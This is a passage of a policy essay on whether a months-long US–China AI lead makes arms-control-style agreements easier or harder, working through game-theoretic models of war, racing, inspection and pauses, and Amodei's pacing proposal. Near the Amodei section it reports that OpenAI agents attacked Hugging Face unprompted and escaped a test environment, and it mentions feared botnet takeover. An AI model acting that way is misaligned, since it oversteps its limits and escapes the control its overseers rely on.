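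It compared the problem to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Chinese models are popular, but China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

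### Is any of this a monopoly?

The United States comes closest to its 1945 position in compute, but this advantage is more like Groves's control of uranium than like having the bomb. Groves predicted that the Soviets would take many years to build a bomb because he thought a shortage of uranium would hold them back, but the shortage slowed them much less than he expected.

Forecasts that Huawei will remain years behind also depend on China continuing to lack something, in this case memory and advanced chipmaking machines. The forecasters have better evidence than Groves had, including satellite images and dismantled chips, and Epoch allowed for smuggling. But Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. A laboratory in Shenzhen has already built a prototype of the kind of machine that American rules keep out of China, although commercial production is probably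 years away.

The United States does not fully control its own chip supply either. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The larger difference is that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb without enough uranium, while China, with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, has built models that trail the best American ones by months. Restricted models such as Mythos Preview come closer to giving the United States a monopoly, because for a time they can do things that no known Chinese model can. But scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview about nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it, whereas the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years.

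## Does a narrow gap make an agreement harder to reach?

A narrow gap makes an agreement harder to enforce, because a country seven months ahead has little time to notice cheating and respond. It may also make an agreement easier to accept, because two rivals at about the same level can make the same promises. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much each side thinks it would lose by coming second.

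Most of the reasoning for these claims comes from mathematical models of war, arms races and AI development. The models are far too simple to predict what the US and China will do, but they are useful for working out exactly why a short lead would matter.

### Why a bargain that both sides want can fail

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon wrote that the central puzzle about war is why it happens anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a bargain that both sides now prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Both states would like the rising one to promise not to exploit its future strength, but they know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant, as Political Violence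 at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power has to be. In his model, two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either side can stop bargaining and use force to lock in a share for good, but this destroys part of the benefit. Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what each side can secure by force at time $t$, and let $B$ be the total value of all present and future benefits. The number $\delta$, just below 1, is the weight each side gives to next period's benefits compared with this period's. If side 1 is growing stronger, the bargain fails when

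$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

The left side is the growth in side 1's power, and the right side is what the two sides save by not fighting. Side 1 can give up everything it has now and promise a generous share later, but side 2 won't believe that side 1 will later accept less than it could take by force. Side 2 therefore fights if it could get more by fighting today than the most side 1 can credibly offer.

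The condition is simpler if power changes only once and both sides are patient. Suppose fighting destroys a share $d$ of the stakes, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by $\Delta$. The bargain then fails when $\Delta > d/(1-d)$.

| Share of the stakes that fighting destroys | Increase in the rising side's chance of winning that breaks the bargain |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
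| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No increase is large enough |

A nuclear war would presumably destroy much more than half of what the United States and China were competing for, so by this reasoning neither should start one over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

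But Powell's condition also applies to less destructive ways of locking in an advantage, and he uses it to explain coups as well as wars. In AI, a government could sabotage its rival's data centres, or abandon the talks and develop AI as fast as it can. These steps would do a government less harm than fighting a war, so a smaller change in power could provoke them.

### Stable, closing and contested leads

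If a breakdown would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a bargain fails when one side expects its chance of prevailing to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

With a large and stable lead, the leader might have a 90 percent chance of prevailing this year and every later year. Fighting would give the weaker side, on average, a tenth of what survived, or 8 percent of the stakes. Both sides would prefer any deal that gave the weaker side between 8 and 28 percent to fighting. An agreement is therefore possible and should last, but the leader gets most of the benefit. Aschenbrenner's plan to make an offer once the United States is certain to win relies on this kind of lead.

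Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90 percent this year but will be 60 percent next year. By forcing a confrontation this year, it can expect 72 percent of the stakes. If it waits, its rival can insist on at least 32 percent, which leaves the leader at most 68, so the leader does better by using its advantage now.

In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely and wrote that the United States might have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell distinguishes this commitment problem, in which a state fights to escape the cost of staying armed, from the kind caused by shifting power. But the letter shows that a leader whose advantage is fading may not respond with a generous offer.

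Stimson drew the opposite conclusion from a fading advantage, because he hoped an early approach would make the Soviet Union a more willing partner. Powell's model can't account for such a change, because it assumes that what each side wants is fixed.

If the lead may change hands, the two sides might have equal chances of prevailing this year, and next year either could have an 80 percent chance. On the day they sign an agreement, neither expects to grow weaker, so there is no immediate commitment problem. But if one side later reaches 80 percent and expects to slip back to 50, it could get 64 percent of the stakes by acting at once and at most 60 percent by waiting. It would then have the same incentive to act early as any leader whose advantage is fading. Swings of ten points would not create this incentive, so the risk depends on how much power a few months of progress provide, which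 an index of model scores does not measure.

Near-equals may also gain by moving first. Suppose a side's chance of prevailing rises by $f$ if it moves first and falls by $f$ if its rival does. The bargain then fails when $2f > d/(1-d)$, which in this example means when $f$ exceeds 12.5 percentage points. A side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the opportunity to move first, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Under an agreement to pause AI development, moving first could mean secretly resuming training.

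A leader's offer also faces another commitment problem that Fearon's work covers, because some concessions make the recipient stronger in the next round of bargaining. Powell's examples are strategic territories such as the Golan Heights, and advanced technology would have the same effect. Fearon showed that a bargain can survive a series of such concessions if each one changes the balance only a little. A leader would therefore be safer sharing AI in small steps than publishing the weights of its best model.

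### How much caution a lead allows

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI without an agreement. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

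A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e = 1$, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the next by $\Delta$. The leader wins, and its safety is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1.

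To check this, take the follower's point of view. It can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least $\Delta$ below the leader's. If the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, the follower can win with a safety of just under $\Delta/e - \Delta$, and that is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)\Delta/e$, which is the same amount, so the follower gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain. (At enmities below 1, the model also has equilibria in which both teams are less careful, and the formula gives the safest one.)

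At full enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

A lead of 0.2 means a rival could erase it by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. Nobody knows how to convert seven months into these units, so the model can't be used to estimate the risk for the United States and China. It does support the claim that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution.

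The teams in this model also choose once and never negotiate. Their predicament gives near-equals a good reason to want an agreement, and nothing in the model would stop them from reaching one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also took account of what their opponent had done in the previous round. If governments behaved the same way, a lead that kept changing hands would be worrying, because each side would be behind for part of the race. But the behaviour of volunteers in a simplified game is weak evidence of how governments would act.

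### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at full enmity:

| What each team knows | Capabilities range from 0 to 1 | Capabilities range from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
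| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

In the second column, capability matters more relative to caution. When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from races in which the teams can see that they are close. By this logic, better tests of Chinese and American models could increase the danger if they showed that the two countries were close.

The result does not always hold. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if both teams' capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

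Information is much more useful once the two sides are trying to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit first.

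These findings are compatible with the 2013 model. The teams in that model can use what they learn only to decide how many corners to cut, whereas rivals with an agreement can use it to check whether the other side is complying.

Other models change what the racers can do or know. According to Fudenberg and Koh, racers in a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe have a reason to wait, because they can learn more before using a risky technology. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as mainly about how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

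### Why inspection is hard

Arms races waste money that rivals could save by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. They think the usual explanation for why states rarely agree to limits, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

Inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own arms. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe to allow, no agreement is possible.

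Leaving out a small discount for the future, cheating is unattractive when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \geq \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is what the agreement saves the two sides together, $G$ is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and $k$ is the cost of trying. Suppose $S$ is 20, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1:

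| Chance that cheating succeeds in a period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 79% |

A narrow gap matters because a country that is close behind needs less time to turn cheating into an advantage. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that is good at nuclear technology needs closer watching, because a secret weapons programme there is more likely to succeed quickly. The need for inspection also depends on how much cheating would change the balance of power. A few hidden nuclear weapons would change it less under a limit of a hundred than under a complete ban, so the limit needs less inspection.

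Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection exposed no other secrets, some level of it would support an agreement however tempting cheating was. With perfect inspection, the other side would see a violation as it began and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. A narrow gap therefore rules out an agreement only if the extra inspection it requires would expose too much. They show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

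Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example of inspection that exposed too much. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, and it could have avoided a war by proving this. But the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and officials in Washington took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

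AI could have the same problem. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that counting explosives doesn't reduce their number, whereas "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal." A country that knows which software flaws its rival plans to exploit can fix them.

An inspector who saw how a company trained its best model could also pass the method to companies in their own country, which would be a particular problem if the two countries were nearly equal in AI. Soviet spies could supply the bomb's secrets but not the uranium or factories needed to build it. A Chinese company that is seven months behind already has data centres and skilled engineers, so it could use a stolen method almost at once.

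Some AI limits would be easier to inspect than others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on assembling the bombs, which could happen at many military bases. Large data centres are more like the plants. Counting their chips should expose fewer secrets than examining the programs they run, but it would be weaker evidence of compliance, since the same chips can serve a chatbot or train a forbidden model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general problem for arms control, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones.

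### What six months of cheating would do

Suppose two countries agree to stop developing more capable AI, but the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader takes six months to find out and another three to restart its own research. The cheating country advances as fast as the leader did at the same stage.

| Lead when the agreement starts | Lead when the leader finds out | Lead when the leader restarts |
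|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | None: the cheat is 2 months ahead |

A leader with a four-year lead could tolerate slow, rather superficial inspections, because it would still be far ahead when it discovered a violation. If detection takes six months, a leader with a seven-month lead would lose almost all of it before learning that the follower had cheated. The follower also needs quick detection, because if the leader cheats, a seven-month gap grows to 13 months before anyone notices.

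The example may exaggerate how fast a follower would catch up, since it could no longer learn from a leader that had stopped. In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

The time each side has to respond to a secret effort shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan calculates that an agreement is worth keeping only while that time is at least 6.89 months. In the model, it falls below that threshold after 18.9 months, and after 24 months a secret effort would catch up in 5.74 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two sides could not sustain an agreement.

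Closer rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the American advantage in chips would make a pause easier to enforce, and selling China more chips as part of the bargain would make enforcement harder.

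Between equally capable countries, an agreement's success depends on how large a lead a violator would need to win decisively. If three months were enough, the agreement would fail, because the minimum response time Gan gives is more than six months.

Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Several of them, including the follower's six-month lag, are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Gan's monitoring costs also leave out the danger of exposing secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, which would add to those costs.

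### The case for parity

Near-equals can more easily write rules that apply to both. When one side is far ahead, the same rule affects each side very differently, as Stimson's proposed halt would have in 1945. War on the Rocks lists the idea that "parity and symmetry should be preserved" among the assumptions about arms control that it says policymakers should question.

A halt in AI today would preserve a much smaller gap than a halt in nuclear weapons would have in 1945. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a country frozen seven months behind could manage tasks half as long as its rival's, and one frozen four years behind could manage tasks less than a hundredth as long. No government with any hope of catching up would permanently accept the larger gap, but a government might accept a factor of two for the sake of safety.

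Near-equals also have more reason to fear losing. A leader that is sure of winning gives up more by stopping than a country with an even chance does. This argument works only if both sides judge their chances realistically. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. When the gap is narrow and estimates of it differ from index to index, both governments may believe that they are about to win.

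Fudenberg and Koh provide the best formal support for the idea that parity helps. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and two firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits whenever the more capable one gets too far ahead of that research. Fudenberg and Koh examine a pattern of restraint in which a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance past the safe level, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the gap closes, the firms pause together, unless they are already too far past the safe level.

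When the risk of disaster is low, restraint of this kind is unstable and tied firms race. When the risk is high, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not. At intermediate risk, either is possible, so two rivals could end up racing even though restraint would also have been stable. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

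They reach a more hopeful conclusion about parity than Gan, mainly because each firm in their basic model can see what the other is doing and respond at once. The theoretical case for parity therefore depends on good monitoring. Near-equals may find it easier to agree on terms, but they need to detect violations much faster than a country with a long lead does.

Equal terms would also be harder to define than a narrow gap in test scores suggests. The United States has several times as many AI chips as China, so an equal limit on chips would mostly restrict the United States, while a ban on distillation would mostly restrict China. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have often served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. Two governments can accept identical obligations in an agreement, each expecting it to favor them.

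### What if the winner does not take all?

The most pessimistic conclusions about narrow gaps assume that coming second would be a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can afford much more caution if enmity is lower:

| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

At an enmity of 0.2, even the small lead allows full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity might be low because being first may not bring a very large advantage, or because a disaster may threaten an economy that the competitors all depend on.

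The other pessimistic results similarly depend on the stakes. A contested lead breaks Powell's bargain only if a few months of progress greatly change the balance of power. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a smaller gain from cheating reduces the inspection needed. If $G$ falls from 60 to 30 and the rest of the earlier example stays the same, the required chance of detection at a 20 percent chance of success falls from 44 percent to about 6 percent. Gan's equal rivals can keep an agreement if a short lead is not decisive.

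Fudenberg and Koh's model depends less on winner-takes-all stakes. Profits rise smoothly with a firm's own capability and fall smoothly with its rival's, but firms still race when the danger is low. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps to explain why. It separates the incentive to race into impatience, each developer's disregard for the risk it imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The first two would remain without a prize.

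So far, no lead in AI has given either country a permanent advantage. If that continues, a violation that gave one side a few extra months would be a setback the other could survive. But a future lead could give one of them a permanent advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would level off, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide the contest.

What governments believe affects negotiations more than who turns out to be right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if both countries place enormous value on being first, they will find it much harder to cooperate even on safety research. Fear of a shared disaster makes cooperation easier, because both countries then expect to gain more by stopping. A government could easily believe both that the winner takes everything and that the race might end in catastrophe.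 It would then have strong reasons to sign an agreement, and also to cheat on it if it thought it could avoid being caught.

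## Does a narrow gap make early talks more urgent?

Stimson wanted to approach Moscow early because he expected the American lead to end. A seven-month lead seems to make early talks even more urgent. But a country can use its lead either to bargain or to take time making its models safer, and if it slows down alone, it has less of a lead left to bargain with.

### What delay costs the leader

An offer to share technology is valuable to a rival because it provides something earlier than the rival could have got it alone. If Washington waits six months before making the offer, the loss depends on what it is offering:

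| What the rival would get | Time saved if offered now | Time saved if offered in six months |
|---|---|---|
| The means to build the bomb, in September 1945 | 4 years | 3½ years |
| One particular AI model that is 7 months ahead | 7 months | 1 month |
| Whatever American model is best at the time, if the gap stays the same | 7 months | 7 months |

(Stimson's plan did not include the first item, but his critics thought he was giving it away.) Any one AI model loses its bargaining value far faster than the bomb did. The overall American position loses value only if the gap closes, and the evidence on whether it is closing is mixed.

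American leverage could also fall while the gap in models stays the same. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, discusses three conditions for economic pressure to work, drawn from the security scholar William Norris. The country applying the pressure must need the relationship less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept.

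Andrade uses these conditions to explain why tariffs and export controls failed, but they can also be used to judge a leader's offer. Access to American models is a weak offer because Chinese companies already have substitutes that are only months older. Chips are a stronger one, since Huawei can make so few. But Beijing has avoided buying the Nvidia H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell because it wants to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

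China also has leverage. It controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals used in products such as missiles and drones, and in 2025 it promised to keep exporting them in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" now that Beijing can retaliate by withholding them. The American offer of chips will probably lose value as China learns to make its own, but this will take years rather than months. The case for holding talks before the 2030s is therefore much stronger than the case for holding them this spring.

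### How much caution seven months can buy

Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, used almost the same words to argue for speed. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", "so really, every month counts". But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on safety.

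If China keeps its present pace, a United States seven months ahead can stop for seven months before China draws level. It could also slow down instead of stopping, which would take longer to use up the lead but would not gain any more time:

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Months by which American progress is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
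| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 28 | 7 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |

As long as China keeps going at full speed, the delay equals the lead. A longer delay requires either a bigger lead or slower progress in China.

Trump rejects the trade. On 13 September 2026 he said he worried about ceding the American edge and that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He has also warned of a "deep second position". By the arithmetic above, the United States would fall seven months behind only if it stopped for 14 months while China continued at full speed. A pause of a few months would take away only part of its lead. The warning is stronger if AI is about to speed up its own development, because a short lag could then grow.

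### Amodei's year or two

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to emphasise getting ahead. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with a co-author, Amodei (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world. By the following year he wanted the industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, unprompted. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

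He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but he wrote that newer models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

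Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
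3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He denied that this meant halting training, and he claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", he wrote, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length. He argued that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if those projects escaped the risks, he warned, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

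Democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead, so Amodei wanted to increase their lead. According to Kumari's summary in *AI slow down* (2026), he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights. He believed these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

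Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within a year but expected the wider lead to take at least three. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips might set Chinese models back by about two months, which would extend a seven-month lead to nine, still short of one year, let alone two. For the near future, his plan works only if China slows down as well, either by agreement or because it has less to copy.

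Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but calls Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese one a better model in October. These are fair questions, and they also apply to Trump's "deep second position". If a lead of a few months is not decisive for China, the same is true for the United States, and Washington can give up some of its lead.

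### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk offers the best reason to think the United States could gain more than seven months. It estimates that Chinese companies would be about 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to learn from and would slow down too. Similarly, in Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind needed 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Twelve months would reach the lower end of Amodei's year or two.

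ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies could slow down. They could limit the computing power they use for research. If each doubling of compute adds about three months of progress, halving it would shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it to a quarter would erase nearly all of the lead. Or they could keep building at full speed but test new models for an extra six months before releasing them. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change.

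Delaying releases preserves the lead better but does much less to reduce the danger Amodei described. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so a later release would not have stopped them.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the seven-month gap matters less than the fact that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On his account, the United States could therefore let its lead run out while it worked on safety and still pull ahead again later.

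Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If an American company used twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and would need about 17 months to rebuild a seven-month lead. For most of that time, the two countries would be nearly level, and racing countries have the least room for caution when they are level. Parrack also concedes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights, and that American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state.

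He has a good answer to the objection that caution takes too much time. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of them.

If ChinaTalk and Parrack are right, the United States could slow down for the first few months without an agreement, which would make talks with China less urgent for that purpose. But the slowdown could not extend into a second year without an agreement, because China would eventually catch up if the United States kept holding back.

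### Rules before interests harden

Andrade argues that AI is still young enough to govern. Perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China work at the frontier, while the trade war involved some 50,000 exporters who could reroute their goods. A rule that the two governments negotiate now "will bind, whereas in five years, it may not." Chinese laboratories already sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately.

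A narrow gap strengthens this argument. If the companies just behind the frontier publish their weights, others can download them, and a dangerous ability can spread beyond those two dozen organisations within months of its first appearance. The bomb could not spread this way in 1945 because building one required factories.

But some interests are already entrenched. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, saw room for cooperation on AI that behaves in ways its creators did not intend. He doubted that either country would give up using AI to discover unknown software flaws, recruit agents or disrupt enemy systems. Andrade's essay itself mentions that the Pentagon banned Claude after Anthropic insisted on conditions for military use, which suggests that a government can't easily direct the company.

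Rules can also come too early. If Amodei is right that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, a treaty signed that year might have limited the wrong things.

### Why both sides might prefer to wait

When the gap keeps changing, each government can believe it will bargain from a better position next year. Amodei expects export controls to widen the American lead, and Xi is spending heavily so that China can make every part of its own AI systems. Either government may even think it worth waiting for the next model release.

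Suppose the two governments are dividing something worth 100. Washington expects to be able to insist on 70 next year, and Beijing expects to be able to insist on 50. No division today can satisfy both, because their expectations add up to 120. They will agree now only if they think they would lose at least 20 between them by waiting.

The most likely harm from waiting is a disaster in the meantime. But the two governments describe the danger differently. Trump thinks winning is part of the solution. Chinese leaders have warned about the risks from foreigners with advanced AI, and in September a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage to hold back other countries' innovation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government that mainly fears the other side's AI will see delay as dangerous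 and respond by building faster. Only the fear of an accident that would hurt both countries makes an early bargain more attractive to both.

Washington and Beijing may also disagree about what a large lead would do. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. "To China, it could look like a closing window," he writes. If so, talks are safer before anyone has a commanding lead, and waiting until the United States has clearly won, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would be dangerous.

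### An offer to stay behind

China's reaction to Amodei's essay showed how such an offer can look to the country that is behind. The state-run *Global Times* called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Two days later, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts saw little difference between Amodei and the American officials who opposed him. The experts said both wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

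*Global Times* would probably have attacked any American proposal, but on this point it had evidence. Amodei asked democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still urged Washington to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Slowing down American companies would be a real concession, but China would stay short of chips. Stimson's proposed halt also favoured the country in the lead, but he offered to impound the American bombs.

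Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society described the problem to WYSO from Beijing's side: if the United States wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The narrower the gap, the less reason China has to accept permanent second place, since it can hope to catch up soon. It might more readily accept a limit that was temporary or applied only to particular dangers.

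### Who gains from long talks?

American sceptics worry that caution would give China time to catch up. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge.

Their objection applies to slowing down, which talks need not involve. If both countries keep building while their diplomats meet, the gap stays the same. China gains time only if Washington slows its companies or postpones new restrictions for the talks. Before the September summit, the administration had held off from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, partly for fear of losing rare earths. Yet in November the rule on rented chips took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so talking to China had not delayed new restrictions for long.

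The leader can also use negotiations to gain time. The American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to nine in 1946, while the United Nations was discussing how to control atomic weapons.

### Opening talks and signing limits

A narrow gap makes early talks more urgent because both countries will soon have the same dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours expects China to match the most worrying capabilities of American AI about six months later. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union had four years before both had nuclear weapons. If American and Chinese officials don't meet until a dangerous model appears, they may have half a year before both countries have one.

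Some early measures hardly depend on who is ahead. Andrade proposes a channel for reporting incidents with AI in military command systems, which would need one official on each side with the authority to use it. In 2024, when American models were well ahead, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's list of possible agreements also begins with modest ones, such as banning certain dangerous uses and testing models for severe risks.

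Amodei thinks signing a limit on the overall pace of AI would be much harder because the incentive to break it could be enormous. In his view, any agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that a violation would not give one side an overwhelming military advantage. If two nearly equal rivals signed a limit on pace before they could verify compliance, each would have good reason to cheat first.

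Inspectors would need to catch a violation within weeks, and designing a system that could do so might take longer than the American lead will last. The two governments would therefore have to start working on it well before either was ready to sign an agreement.

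## Which past negotiations took place between near-equals?

The race for the hydrogen bomb is the closest historical match to a lead of months, and it produced no negotiation. In 1949 and 1952, American advisers suggested a bargain with Moscow before either side had the weapon, but no one proposed it to the Soviet Union. The great powers did reach agreements over battleships in 1922 and missiles in 1972, when each could count most of what the others had.

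### The Fermi–Rabi pledge

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic (fission) bomb to set off a much larger explosion in which hydrogen atoms fuse. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, several American physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers about the proposal. They were chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory.

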